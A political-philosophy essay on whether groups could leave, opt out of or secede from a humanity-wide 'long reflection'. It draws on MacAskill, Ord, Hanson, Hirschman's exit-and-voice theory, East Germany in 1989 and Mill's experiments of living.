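# Exit and opt-out rights during a humanity-wide period of reflection

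## What the reflection would ask of groups, and the ways a group could leave

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from extinction, avoids irreversible acts while it works out what is valuable. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord gave the best-known accounts of the idea between 2018 and 2022. Both are longtermists, who believe that people in the far future matter as much as people alive now and that present decisions should reflect this.

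MacAskill and Ord mostly write about what humanity as a whole should do. But people belong to states, religions and tribes, some of which may not want to take part in a period of reflection, or may join and later want to leave. Political theorists have argued for centuries over whether a group may leave a state and on what terms. Very few writers have asked this about the long reflection, so most of the relevant arguments concern ordinary states, churches or associations. How well those arguments apply depends on what the reflection would require of a group, and the sources differ considerably on that.

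### Where the idea comes from

*Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and one of the first accounts of the reflection. Kant championed international cooperation but also ranked the races by moral worth. MacAskill argues that people today are probably making moral mistakes of the same size without noticing, and that humanity would carry those mistakes along if it settled other star systems now.

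MacAskill proposes reducing the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then waiting to settle other star systems or build civilisation in any one direction until people have studied what is of value. He imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. That delay would be one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future, equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

The interview also contains a political argument that matters more for exit than the figures do. People disagree too much about the ideal future to unite behind any single picture of it. MacAskill suggested that they might still unite behind the reflection itself, since every value system stands to gain from a period in which people learn more and nobody closes off any options. If a group understands this offer and still declines it, that is evidence against the claim.

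Estimates of the reflection's length vary enormously. *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, cites "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from a 2019 research agenda at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill in a second interview of 2018, with the podcaster Lucas Perry. What a group gives up by waiting depends heavily on which figure is right. A group can postpone its plans for a century, but it would probably not survive as a people through a wait of a million years.

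In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, Ord placed the long reflection second in a three-phase plan. Humanity first reaches existential security, then holds the reflection, and finally achieves its potential in whatever form the reflection has favoured. In an interview about the book with Andy Fitch, he said he would leave to the reflection questions such as how to govern a growing number of planets, and whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common or change in different directions. He did not want life to stop during this period, which *The Precipice* compares to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries while people got on with everything else. Ord asks for confidence in the broad direction before each bold step, not a finished moral theory.

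In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put more weight on the danger that one set of values might become permanently dominant. In *Will MacAskill*, an interview recorded shortly before the book came out, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a thousand years of reflection might undo moral gains that humanity had made partly by luck. MacAskill replied that moral change is not a random walk and that good arguments influence what people believe, though only as a weak force. The point of the reflection is to give that force time to act before anyone takes a drastic step. A group attached to its existing values could cite Patel's worry as its reason for staying out, and MacAskill's admission that the force is weak would help its case.

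The book also gives a strategic reason for ruling out permanent control, in a passage that the philosopher Eric Schliesser quotes at length in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). If everyone can see that such control is not an option, nobody needs to race for it, and rivals have less reason to skimp on precautions or use military force. That assurance has to convince everybody, and a group outside the arrangement is the one party the others cannot be sure about.

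### Security, lock-in and irreversible acts

Existential security is a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. Ord puts the risk of such a catastrophe in this century at one in six. If that rate never falls, Jebari and Adler (2025) calculate in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years is 84 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through a 10,000-year reflection without one, humanity would have to hold the total risk from everyone able to cause a catastrophe to about one in a million per year. A world would be secure against nuclear war, for example, if nobody could use the weapons without the agreement of several separate authorities and if that system of control lasted. Disarmament that any government could reverse would lower the risk but not ensure that it stayed low.

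Lock-in is an event after which one set of values or institutions persists for an extremely long time and hardly anyone can change it. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from Forethought, which researches the long-term future, includes distributions of power in its definition. It also discusses persistent path-dependence, where an early event continues to strongly influence the outcome. In a hypothetical MacAskill gave Patel, communism wins the twentieth century's contest of ideas and becomes the creed of a world government, which might then use anti-ageing technology, cloning or artificial intelligence to keep its society communist for ever.

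An act is irreversible if no later generation can undo its effects without unbearable losses. A radio message to another star system is irreversible because it travels at the speed of light and nothing sent later can catch it. The message may not lock anything in, since there may be nobody to receive it. Lock-in can also happen without any single irreversible act, through a series of elections or conquests, each of which opponents could have reversed at the time. So a ban on irreversible acts and a ban on lock-in would apply to different groups. In *The Precipice*, Ord is concerned with acts that could plausibly fix substantial parts of the long-term future. Restraint, the central duty of the reflection, covers those acts. A country that fells an ancient forest does something it cannot undo, but it does not breach this duty.

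According to the EA Forum, the blogger Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson have objected to the order of Ord's phases. They argue that removing nearly all existential risk will itself require large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and human enhancement, which the reflection was meant to discuss. This matters for groups because the institutions that keep the world safe will already exist when the reflection begins. If a people objects to those institutions, any terms for leaving will have been set before the reflection started.

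Ord concedes part of this in *The Precipice*, noting that protecting humanity means locking in a few constraints to prevent much worse lock-in later. He suggests a commitment that, like a constitution, is very hard to overturn but still possible to revise.

### Thin, thick and fast versions

On a thin reading, the reflection is a public conversation inside a safe world. Ord told Fitch that many people would have other projects to pursue, and that people could take part in the conversation "if they wished". On this reading, groups would have to accept only the international rules needed to keep a few states from ruining the future of all the others. Within those rules, a people may live and think as it likes. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* reproduces a text in which Ord writes that an institution to govern existential risks would need strong and lasting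 support, and that nations would have to give up some sovereignty for it. He adds that national constitutions show institutional constraints can last for hundreds of years. The outcome of the reflection also stays open. Ord mentioned to Fitch the possibility of settling millions of worlds, each starting out differently and deciding for itself, perhaps under a constitution that stops them from making war on one another.

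A thick reading takes the language of a common project literally. Humanity conducts one inquiry, everybody owes it something, and its answer binds them all. Neither MacAskill nor Ord defends that combination. MacAskill said in 2018 that the reflection might end in a compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss. But he also gave the best reason for wanting a common answer. In the conversation with Perry, he considered dividing the universe into ten billion shares, one for each person, and letting the owners trade. He expected a pretty good outcome, though he worried that there may be a correct moral view and that many people might miss it under such a division. Anyone who shares that worry has a motive for binding the groups most likely to go wrong, and these may well be the groups that most want to leave.

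*For A Deep Reflection*, a recent online essay by a colleague of the Forethought researchers, starts from *The Precipice* but proposes a shorter wait. It argues that freezing progress for 1,000 years is impossible and unnecessary, because once AI can automate intellectual work, AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than people could in a millennium. It still insists that private actors should not transform the universe through accidental and unplanned decisions before the reflection is finished.

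A short reflection is easier for a group to sit through but gives it less time to leave. A five-year wait is a small sacrifice, and most of the people who agreed to it will still be alive at the end, so nobody has to keep a promise made by remote ancestors. But a region that wants independence has to hold a vote, settle its borders and divide debts, and if it learns in the fourth year that the result will go against it, it may not have enough time left. It would also have to trust reasoning that its own members might be unable to check. MacAskill told Perry in 2018 that it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least at first.

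The thin, thick and fast versions all leave open how much power the central institutions would hold. Jebari and Adler use the phrase "world system of governance" for anything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a centralised world state with a monopoly on force, and they regard these as quite similar in their effect on extinction risk. They differ greatly for a group that wants to leave, because a member of a voluntary union can withdraw. The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt, whose work Jebari and Adler summarise, expects a world state within about 200 years, because states and peoples want a guaranteed right to recognition and only an authority that can stop states from opting out could enforce it. On his account, the lack of an exit is part of what members want from the arrangement. Wendt was explaining how states behave and was not writing about a long reflection,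 but a reflection that relied on such a state for its security would also lack an exit.

### Four duties

To say that a group "joins" the reflection runs together several things that it might owe.

A group might owe people, time and arguments to the common inquiry. Ord's version does not require this. A thick version would, and some groups could not comply in good faith. A community that takes its central beliefs from revelation does not regard them as open to revision, even if it attends the discussions. Schliesser presses this point against *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill wants to preserve a plurality of values, but accepting deep moral disagreement also means tolerating close-minded and morally cautious people, and Schliesser finds no political theory in the book that makes room for them. Such people fear becoming party to ends they find repugnant, and having a say in the debate does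 not relieve that fear.

Restraint is separate from participation, since a group can observe it without joining the debate. The burden falls unevenly. A fishing village gives up nothing by agreeing not to send self-copying machines to other galaxies, while a state with the rockets ready gives up a great deal. Restraint may also be a large sacrifice for a movement whose members want to redesign their own minds irreversibly.

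Enforcement means paying for and submitting to the inspectors, courts and penalties that make the rules effective. Jebari and Adler expect a world system to tax or sanction countries that will not cooperate and to compensate those that make the necessary investments. A group might keep strictly to restraint and still refuse inspection, as a law-abiding household might refuse to let the police in without a warrant, but outsiders cannot tell this group from one with something to hide. Of all the duties, enforcement may well weigh most on daily life. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that an uncritical embrace of security thinking leads towards "pervasive planetary surveillance", and they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world" as the most dramatic sign of it.

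Accepting the result is the last duty to begin and could last the longest. The other duties end when the reflection does, except those still needed for security, but a binding result takes effect only then. In the thin version, acceptance might require little more than keeping the peace between different civilisations, while in the thick version it could mean living permanently by a moral view that one's own people rejected. If that view turned out to be mistaken, the reflection would itself have produced lock-in. Schliesser's point about authority applies most strongly to this duty. He writes that MacAskill and the movement around him presume to act as humanity's part-legislators without having received consent from the living, let alone from people yet to come.

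The thin version requires only restraint and enforcement, while the thick version requires all of these duties. In the AI-assisted version, machines would do most of the thinking, so a group might have almost nothing to contribute, but it would still have to hold back for some years and then live with the result.

### Five ways out

Political theorists use "exit" to mean leaving an arrangement, and "voice" to mean trying to change it from within through complaint, argument, protest or voting. A group could exit the long reflection in several ways, which differ in how much the group would leave behind.

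The mildest way to leave is to refuse to take part. The group stays where it is, sends nobody to the debate and ignores what the debaters say. An opt-out from a rule is more formal. The group remains a member, but the authority excuses it from a particular duty, much as a state may excuse pacifists from military service but still tax them.

In individual migration, people or families move from one community to another. MacAskill favours it in *What We Owe the Future* as a way of finding out which societies serve people better. If the reflection covers the whole Earth, though, there is nowhere outside it to move to. A migrant can change neighbours, local laws and schools, but will still be under the same restraint.

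A group that secedes takes its territory with it. It can secede from its state or from the common authority, but only withdrawing from the common authority counts as leaving the reflection. A province that breaks away from its state and then joins the global arrangement in its own name still has the same duties, although different people now represent it.

A group that settles space leaves the Earth and, if it goes far enough, gets beyond anyone's power to stop it. In MacAskill's 2018 description, humanity refrains from moving to the stars for as long as the reflection lasts, so a group that settles another star system, unlike one that takes another way out, breaks that restraint just by leaving, whatever it does afterwards.

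Leavers are groups that have left by any of these routes. The comparison below of the ways of leaving with the duties assumes that the reflection covers the Earth and that secession means withdrawing from the common authority.

| Way out | Participation | Restraint | Enforcement | Acceptance of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to take part | Escapes | Still bound | Still bound | Still bound |
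| Opt-out from a rule | Only if exempt | Only if exempt | Only if exempt | Only if exempt |
| Individual migration | Depends on the new community | Still bound | Still bound | Still bound |
| Secession | Escapes | Escapes in law | Escapes in law | Escapes in law |
| Space settlement | Escapes | Escapes in fact, if out of reach | Escapes in fact, if out of reach | Escapes in fact, if out of reach |

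A group that has escaped "in law" no longer belongs to the authority, but its former partners can still reach it with sanctions, blockades or troops. A group that has escaped "in fact" may have no legal right to its freedom, but nobody can take that freedom away. Opting out is the only way of leaving that the authority can tailor to a single duty, which makes it the most useful to negotiators and the hardest to judge in general. Excusing a monastery from the debate would barely affect the rest of humanity, but excusing a space agency from restraint could defeat the purpose of the reflection.

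A group that escapes a duty may still owe it. If a group is bound to restraint because it once agreed to it, withdrawing might release it. But if it is bound because certain acts would wrong everyone else, leaving changes nothing, just as emigrants do not gain a right to poison a river that flows into their old country. Paying dues for a debating chamber seems to be the first kind of obligation, and not seizing the galaxy seems to be the second. Submitting to enforcement is harder to classify, because a group can fairly say that it owes the others restraint but not submission to their inspectors.

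### A people that never joined, and a state that half joined

The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal, have driven off visitors for generations, and Indian law forbids outsiders to approach them. If a long reflection began tomorrow, they would contribute nothing to it, pay for none of it and never hear of its rules. They would also pose no danger to it, because they have no means of locking in the long-term future, so they would observe its restraint fully without having agreed to. It would be strange to say that they had left, since nobody had asked them to join and they had not even refused.

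The Sentinelese would take no part in the reflection, but nothing about them threatens its purpose, so requiring everybody to participate would harm them without improving safety. The result could still affect them, since a decision to rebuild the solar system or change human nature would reach their island too. Hobson and Corry point out that people who spoke for humanity have often classed some human beings with nature, as savages, and excluded them from humanity. A reflection that treated isolated peoples as part of nature would repeat this. Holding them to an answer they had no part in reaching would wrong them in a different way. Perhaps the most defensible course is to ensure that the result leaves them room to go on as they are.

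A state could also do the reverse. It could send its best philosophers to the assembly, pay its share of the budget and speak often, while announcing that it does not accept restraint and building self-copying probes to claim distant resources before anybody else can. Despite taking full part in the assembly, it would have exempted itself from restraint, the only rule that everybody else needed it to keep.

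The state's good record in the assembly does not offset this, and may make matters worse. The other members know it can launch if the argument goes badly, so they have reason to flatter it or to hurry. Some will start fleets of their own. MacAskill hoped to prevent this race by giving everyone an assurance, but one well-armed participant is enough to undermine it. If the same state had left the assembly and stopped its payments, but kept its rockets on the ground under inspection, the assembly would have lost some good philosophers, but the rest of the world would have been almost as safe.

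Whether a state has left depends on its capacity as well as its will. A state that rejects the restraint in speeches but has no means of breaching it is closer to the Sentinelese than to the state with the probes. The worrying case in practice is likely to be less clear-cut, with a capable state claiming to keep the restraint but refusing to let anyone check. Whether that state has left is a question about enforcement, and the answer depends on how much uncertainty the others can accept, which is not much over 10,000 years at the odds that existential security demands.

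### The dilemma

In an ordinary state, the possibility of leaving is one limit on those who govern, since dissatisfied people can withdraw their labour, taxes or territory. An authority over all of humanity would face no such limit if nobody could leave. Its subjects would still have a voice, and perhaps courts and elections, but these work only as long as the authority respects them. Hobson and Corry fear that an institution charged with humanity's survival would serve a dominant set of interests "posing as humanity". Ord himself lists a world in chains, ruled by a totalitarian regime with global power, among the ways humanity could lose its future. An institution able to hold every group to the reflection for centuries would already have many of the powers such a regime would need.

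Letting groups leave is also dangerous, because one departure could affect everyone. When a province leaves an ordinary country, the loss is serious but the country survives. A group that left the reflection with the means to seize distant resources, or to build a power that no one could later dislodge, might determine the long-term future by itself, and the groups that had kept the rules would have no second chance. Bostrom makes a similar argument about the vulnerable world, where a technology exists that lets a few people destroy civilisation, so even one state failing to control it is too many. Allowing exit on any terms could therefore let one group decide the matter for everyone who stayed, although banning exit would remove one of the ordinary checks on the authority over the reflection.

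## How the possibility of leaving restrains those in charge

An authority over the reflection could go wrong even if no tyrant took it over. In 2021 Robin Hanson objected that the reflection might never end, because the people living under it would come to like it and a few of them could stop the rest from ending it.

Hanson begins with ordinary social change, in which many people make similar local choices over time. Millions of families might leave the countryside, for instance, or stop teaching their children a minority language, without anybody deciding on the overall result. Within a few decades, such choices can add up to changes so broad and deep that they would be extremely hard to reverse, even if reversal remained possible in principle. Hanson thinks this happens all the time. Preventing it for centuries would require coordinating the world far more tightly and intrusively than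 preventing nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics would. He wrote that such an arrangement really would deserve the name "world government".

Children growing up under that government would see little change except in the philosophical debate, and many would come to regard such a world as proper, even ideal. Ending the reflection would also take a strong consensus. If nine in ten people had to agree to end it, any group larger than a tenth of the population could keep it going. Hanson sees a real possibility that it would continue forever, which would be a form of the lock-in that people had set it up to prevent.

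The claim about world government is the weaker part of this argument. Ord's thin version requires only a few international rules, so cities could still grow and languages could die out. The authority might expand its powers because gradual changes can also end in lock-in, but it would not have to. The drift in attitudes and the veto are harder to answer, because they would threaten even a narrow restraint that lasted for thousands of years. People tend to prefer what they are used to, and for most of human history technology hardly changed within a lifetime, so a static society might suit them. Felix Stocker asked why humanity would ever want to stop a collective philosophy project if it could keep one up for 10,000 years.

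A defender can reasonably reply that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction, but should still want a way to end it and want the people in charge to have a reason to listen. Political scientists have studied for half a century whether the possibility of leaving provides such a reason.

### Hirschman's theory

Most of that work goes back to *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman. The book begins with an organisation in decline, such as a firm whose product gets worse, a union whose leaders stop doing their job, or a government whose services deteriorate. Dissatisfied people can leave, or they can stay and complain.

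Hirschman thought economists had neglected complaint and political scientists had neglected departure. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* recounts his example of the economists' neglect, which was Milton Friedman's case for school vouchers. Friedman wanted parents to express their views on a school by moving their children to another one, without having to go through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that somebody with less training in economics might think the direct way to express a view is to express it.

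Exit needs no coordination. Customers leave separately, sales fall, and the managers look for the cause. Voice takes more effort, because people have to find one another, agree on a complaint and press it, but managers learn from it what is wrong. An organisation can stay in good condition by attending to either. A firm with many competitors watches its sales, while a monopoly has to develop ways of hearing its customers, because they have nowhere else to go.

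People who could leave may get their way without leaving. In 2017 the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder set this out in a formal model, which Schoppa examines. In the model, a government takes something from a citizen, who may leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives way only if the citizen would lose less by leaving than he would gain from the concession, and the government needs him to stay more than it needs what it took. The three illustrate this with the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to complain, because they knew it could move its money abroad.

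In Hirschman's account, loyal members stay and argue after others would have left, which gives leaders time to repair the damage before the organisation collapses. The political theorist Brian Barry called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" that could explain almost any outcome. He also pointed out that whether to leave and whether to speak are separate decisions, so people can protest as they leave or stay and say nothing. Silence matters a good deal for the reflection because an authority might easily mistake it for consent.

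Exit can also weaken the people who stay. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children, and they are also the ones who would have complained most. The school then loses its best critics, which its officials may welcome. Hirschman called the relation between exit and voice "hydraulic" because pressure released through one is no longer available to the other. He expected the worst results where people have some alternatives but not many. If three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, a buyer who switches from one to another puts very little pressure on any of them.

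### When the critics leave first

Departures can change a group's policy even if nobody changes their mind. In a small example, nine members hold views numbered 1 to 9, one each. The group's policy is the median view, or halfway between the two middle views when the number of members is even. Members want to leave when the policy is more than 3 away from their own view, but only those above the median are able to.

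| Members present | Policy | Members more than 3 away | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 5 | 1 and 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 8 | 4.5 | 1 and 8 | 8 |
| 1 to 7 | 4 | None | Nobody |

Member 8 would have accepted the original policy and leaves only because member 9 has left. Member 1 was as unhappy as member 9 at the start but was not in a position to leave, and now has a policy he can accept. The policy has moved from 5 to 4, although nobody has changed their mind.

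The policy shifts because some members have the means to leave and others don't. If member 1 could also leave, he and member 9 would both go, members 2 to 8 would remain, and the policy would stay at 5. The policy shifts further when members are less tolerant. If they tolerate a distance of only 2, members 9, 8, 7 and 6 leave in turn and the policy ends at 3. The rule for ties also matters. If an even-numbered group took the higher of its two middle views, the policy would still be 5 after member 9 left, and member 8 would stay.

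A threat to leave could have the opposite effect. If the other members needed member 9's money, they might raise the policy to 6 to keep him, and he would benefit from the right to leave without using it. So the right to leave can move policy towards a discontented member or away from him, depending on whether the others need him enough to bargain.

### East Germany in 1989

Hirschman's 1970 theory held that departures mostly weaken protest. He revised that view in *Exit, Voice and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), after the two worked together in East Germany. For most of the state's forty years, emigration and protest had been alternatives. Then East Germans left for the West through Hungary while others demonstrated in the major cities, and together they brought down the communist government.

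The two movements met in Leipzig. *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism*, an essay on his work, describes people who were waiting for permission to travel gathering outside the Nikolaikirche church and chanting "Wir wollen raus" ("We want out"). Protesters also chanted "Wir bleiben hier" ("We're staying here"), warning the government that it would not get rid of its critics so easily. The same dissenters often chanted both. The departures showed those who remained that the government had lost control, and people who had kept quiet for years found it easier to speak. Pfaff (2006) later used the case to build a broader theory of collective action in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*.

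East Germany was unusual, however. The communist leaders of Poland and Hungary could start to democratise and hope to protect some of their interests, because their countries would continue to exist. East Germany was half of a divided nation, with a larger, richer and more democratic German state next door. Its leaders could not let people leave freely, and they could not reform without removing the reason for a separate state. Emigration put so much pressure on them because the emigrants had an excellent place to go.

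Hirschman also recognised that rulers may be glad to see their critics leave. For years the East German government got rid of critics by sending them west, and in 1976 it refused to let the singer Wolf Biermann return from a concert tour. A dissident abroad can still write and broadcast, but he cannot organise his former neighbours. But in the mass departures of 1989, the government did not choose who left, and it lost doctors and skilled workers as well as critics.

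Hirschman's own emigration shows how little leaving may restrain a ruler. Heins (2020) quotes him on the young Jews who, like him, left Germany after Hitler took power, leaving a weakened community behind. Hirschman wrote that effective voice was not a practical possibility whether one left or stayed, but he suspected that a repressed sense of guilt was the true origin of his book. Leaving protected the emigrants but did not restrain the government, which wanted them gone. A right to leave the reflection could likewise be worth having as an escape even if it gave nobody any influence over the authority.

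### Cheap exit and people without power

Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that democratic theorists have undervalued exit. They usually assume that people belong to a group and need an effective voice in it. Voice may be enough in a small town meeting. In a large society, though, people with education, organisation and free time are much more likely to be heard, and officials attend most closely to the organised interests they deal with every day. People with few resources usually have no effective voice and lack the means to leave, so they stay silent. An easy and effective way out would give them some power, because leaders would have to cultivate a reputation for trustworthiness and talk to people they could otherwise ignore.

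Warren does not think that markets alone will provide this choice. It has to be "enabled and institutionalized", for instance by a voucher that lets poor parents change schools as rich parents already can. During a reflection, a poor people would have little say in a debate among billions, and a treaty right to withdraw would be worth little to it without land, money to move and a guarantee that its former partners would still trade with it.

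Schoppa doubts that enabled exit would work as Warren hopes. A health provider does not depend on any one patient, especially if another replaces the one who leaves. Schools and hospitals also serve particular areas, so a voucher may give a family two or three poor alternatives. That would be just enough choice to stop people from organising, but too little to make providers compete.

Schoppa thinks those in charge respond well when leaving is very easy, because they fear losing people, and when it is impossible, because people then have a strong reason to act together. He gives the example of a dictator who wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water or buy it elsewhere, so the increase may unite people who had never protested before. People who stay in one place also form the neighbourhood ties that organisers rely on. Between the extremes,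 leaving is too hard to be a credible threat but still tempting enough to weaken protest, so discontented people mostly do nothing.

At the closed end of the scale, voice can work even when protesters are too weak to overthrow the ruler. A dictator might double the price of water, see the first signs of unrest and stop there. Schoppa cites research by Ahmed and Stasavage on agricultural societies, which found that rulers were more likely to set up councils where they found it hard to judge how much tax the peasants could bear. Rulers learned the limit from the councils before the harvest failed or the peasants revolted. But this evidence covers only councils and taxes. Schoppa's broader claim, that government is good at both ends of the scale and worse in the middle, rests on theoretical argument, and he calls for experiments and observational studies to test it.

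In *Exit and Voice*, Carson, writing from the anarchist left, criticises those on the right who want exit to replace democracy. He accepts leaving as such, and notes that people under an oppressive state often find it easier to get round a bad rule than to change it. But he argues that even in a society that distributes its decisions widely, some things, such as workplaces, power networks and shared housing, each need a single policy. If the people affected have no vote, the owner decides and everyone else can only submit or leave. His main example is "Patchwork", a proposal by the writer Curtis Yarvin for tens or even hundreds of thousands of small sovereign countries, each run by a joint-stock corporation without regard to its residents' opinions. Residents who object can move, but only to another country of the same kind.

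Carson's point about single policies applies especially strongly to a long reflection, though he was not writing about one. Restraint is a single policy for all of humanity, because it fails if one capable group ignores it. Being able to choose between thousands of communities would not give anyone a say in that policy. By his reasoning, the people it binds would need a vote on it, however easily they could move.

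### Testing the argument on all of humanity

One can argue from these works that a right to leave would restrain the authority over the reflection. This requires that a discontented group has somewhere to go and the means to get there, that the authority would lose something it needs if the group left, and that the authority can change whatever is driving the group away. If so, the authority has a reason to behave well even before anyone leaves. Hirschman and his successors had firms, schools and states in mind, and each of these conditions is harder to meet when the arrangement covers everyone.

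East Germans who left could go to West Germany, which their government did not control. When a period of reflection covers the whole Earth, migration may well restrain local leaders who want to keep their people, but the global authority loses nobody when people move. It might even prefer that people can escape bad local rulers, because they then have less reason to complain about the global ones. To restrain the global authority by leaving, a group needs a place outside that authority's control, which may not exist until the group creates it by seceding or leaving the Earth.

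The authority could set aside a region for people who wanted nothing to do with the reflection. But the region's independence would depend on the authority's guarantee, and an authority that turned oppressive could close the region just when people most needed it. West Germany was useful to East Germans partly because the East German government had no power over it.

Cost is another problem, because few may be able to afford to use a right that everyone holds on paper. In the reflection, the groups best able to leave would be rich states with armies, industry and perhaps rockets. They would be in the position of the Wallenbergs, and the authority would shape its policies to keep them. Those policies would then suit a poor people less, and it could not bargain by threatening to leave, despite having the same legal right. Warren's remedy is to pay for the exit of those who cannot afford it,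 but the authority would then be funding people's bargaining power against it, and it could cut the funds in a dispute.

Negotiators might settle on a compromise in which groups may leave, but only after a long procedure and at considerable expense. Schoppa's account suggests that this would put less pressure on the authority than a ban on leaving, because it falls in the middle of his scale, where people neither leave nor organise. But pressure only helps if the authority responds to it, and a government with complete control of force can suppress people who have no way out. Rulers in his examples also needed protests or councils to find out what their subjects would bear. An authority with the planetary surveillance that Hobson and Corry fear could already know who was angry and who was talking to whom, and arrest the organisers before a protest began.

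How much the authority would lose if a group left depends on what it needs from that group. Most groups would contribute some money and some people to the debate, and a reflection of ten billion people could do without almost any one of them. The authority could let a fishing village leave, but it might offer almost anything to keep a state with self-replicating probes. Groups would then have bargaining power in proportion to the damage they could do, and a group that felt ignored would have a reason to build something dangerous. The most effective threats would resemble blackmail, whereas a taxpayer who threatens to leave an ordinary state is threatening to withdraw something useful. An authority that gave in to such blackmail would be less free to act for everyone else.

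Weak groups might still matter because their departure could influence the people who stay. If small religious or national communities began to leave, those remaining might doubt MacAskill's claim that every value system stands to gain from the reflection, and start asking for changes. This comes close to what happened in Leipzig, and it is the best reason to think that exit by the powerless could restrain a global authority. It works only if people hear about the departures and can talk about them. An authority that controlled the news could call the leavers cranks or not mention them. It could also let a few troublesome communities go, for the same reasons that East Germany let Biermann go.

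An authority that fears losing people can respond only if it has room to change. It could cut taxes, dismiss abusive inspectors, excuse a community from the debate or translate the proceedings into more languages. It has much less to offer people who are leaving because of restraint itself, since it cannot let one state launch its probes and expect the others to keep theirs on the ground. The constitution-like commitment that Ord suggests would deliberately limit its options further. East Germany's leaders faced a similar problem, because the features that drove people out were also what made it a separate state. A threat to leave would therefore work best against abuses that the reflection doesn't depend on, such as corruption, needless intrusion and contempt for minorities, and worst against its central rule.

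The length of the reflection matters too. Over centuries, leaders could notice a trend in departures, argue about its causes and try a remedy. If the reflection lasted five years, a group might leave before the authority understood why, and the reflection might reach its result before any reform took effect.

### Ending a reflection that will not end itself

Hanson's endless reflection would be a hard case for exit, because many people living under it would be content and see no decline that would make them leave. They would think that the static order was good and that people who wanted to finish the reflection and act on its conclusions were reckless.

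If some of the impatient left, the reflection would be over for them but might last longer for everybody else. In the nine-member example, let each member's view stand for how soon they want the reflection to end, with 9 the most impatient. If members 9 and 8 leave, the remaining group is more patient than before. The effect is just as strong under a voting rule. Suppose that 100 groups take part, two-thirds must agree to end the reflection, and 60 already want to, which leaves them seven votes short. If 30 of those 60 lose patience and leave, the 40 groups blocking an end all remain. Only 30 of the remaining 70 groups (43 per cent) then want to end the reflection, and they are 17 votes short.

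Departures on the scale of those from East Germany in 1989 could still break the deadlock. People who saw others leave might lose their attachment to the static order, and an authority that could no longer enforce its rules might have to give up. But when East Germany ended, its citizens still had a working government because West Germany took over. A failed global authority would have no such successor. If the institutions running the reflection also prevented nuclear war and engineered plagues, their collapse would end both the reflection and existential security. People who left might also end the reflection for everyone by doing something irreversible, and humanity would then have escaped endless delay without having decided anything.

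A gentler option is to offer a way out to the people who are blocking an end to the reflection period. Some of them may care mainly about keeping the life they know, and they might let the others proceed if they had a guarantee they trusted that they could go on living that way in their own territory. Usually it is the discontented who leave, but here it would be the contented, and they would exchange a veto over everyone's future for a claim on one part of it. The offer would not satisfy people who think the proposed next step is wrong wherever it happens, such as those who believe that filling the galaxy with a certain kind of mind would be a moral disaster.

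A different voting rule would deal with Hanson's veto more directly. The reflection could expire at fixed intervals unless a majority voted to renew it, so a tenth of the population could no longer prolong it alone. But if most people had come to love the static world, they would renew it every time, and the dissenting minority would have only the right to leave. They could still get out, but threatening to leave would not shorten the reflection if nobody in the majority would miss them. A minority powerful enough to frighten the majority might get the reflection ended early, whether or not it had reached an answer.

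## Whether separate communities would make the reflection think better

If most people are content and outvote a minority, the minority might still be right. If its members could leave and live by their own view, the people who stayed could see how it turned out. Leaving could then help the reflection by producing knowledge that a single debate would not, even if the authority did not mind losing them and no one felt pressure to change.

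### Experiments of living

The classic argument of this kind is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that people are fallible and that most of their truths are only half-truths. He used this to defend first free speech and then freedom of action. He wanted "different experiments of living" so that people could judge a way of life by its results as well as by the arguments for it. Mill accepted that customs are evidence of what earlier generations learned from experience. But he argued that their experience may have been too narrow, that they may have misread it, and that their conclusions may not suit people with unusual circumstances or characters.

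Mill thought that only a few people would try anything others would want to copy, and that a society could have those few only if it left everyone free. He made the same argument about whole nations, crediting Europe's progress to the different paths its peoples had taken. Each would gladly have forced the others onto its own path but rarely succeeded for long, and in time each accepted the good things the others had found. He contrasted this with China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years because it taught everyone the same maxims. His picture of China is a caricature, but his fear that Europe would go the same way is close to Hanson's fear about the reflection.

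This defence covers only what people do at their own risk. It would cover a community that tries a new form of marriage or property, but not one that launches self-copying probes, because a mistake with the probes would harm everyone else too. The Europeans Mill described also learned from one another because they stayed in contact. A community that broke off all communication might discover something important without anyone else hearing of it.

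However, contact can also make communities more alike. Mill listed better communications and "a rapid flow of changes of residence" among the causes that were reducing the differences between people. People who move take their habits with them and pick up new ones, so free movement may gradually reduce the variety that makes it informative.

### Choosing where to live

A government cannot easily find out how much its citizens value public goods, which are things people enjoy in common, such as a police force. Someone who expects to enjoy the service whatever she says has a reason to understate its value and let others pay. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) proposes a solution for local government. If many towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, people show what they want by choosing where to live, much as shoppers do by choosing what to buy.

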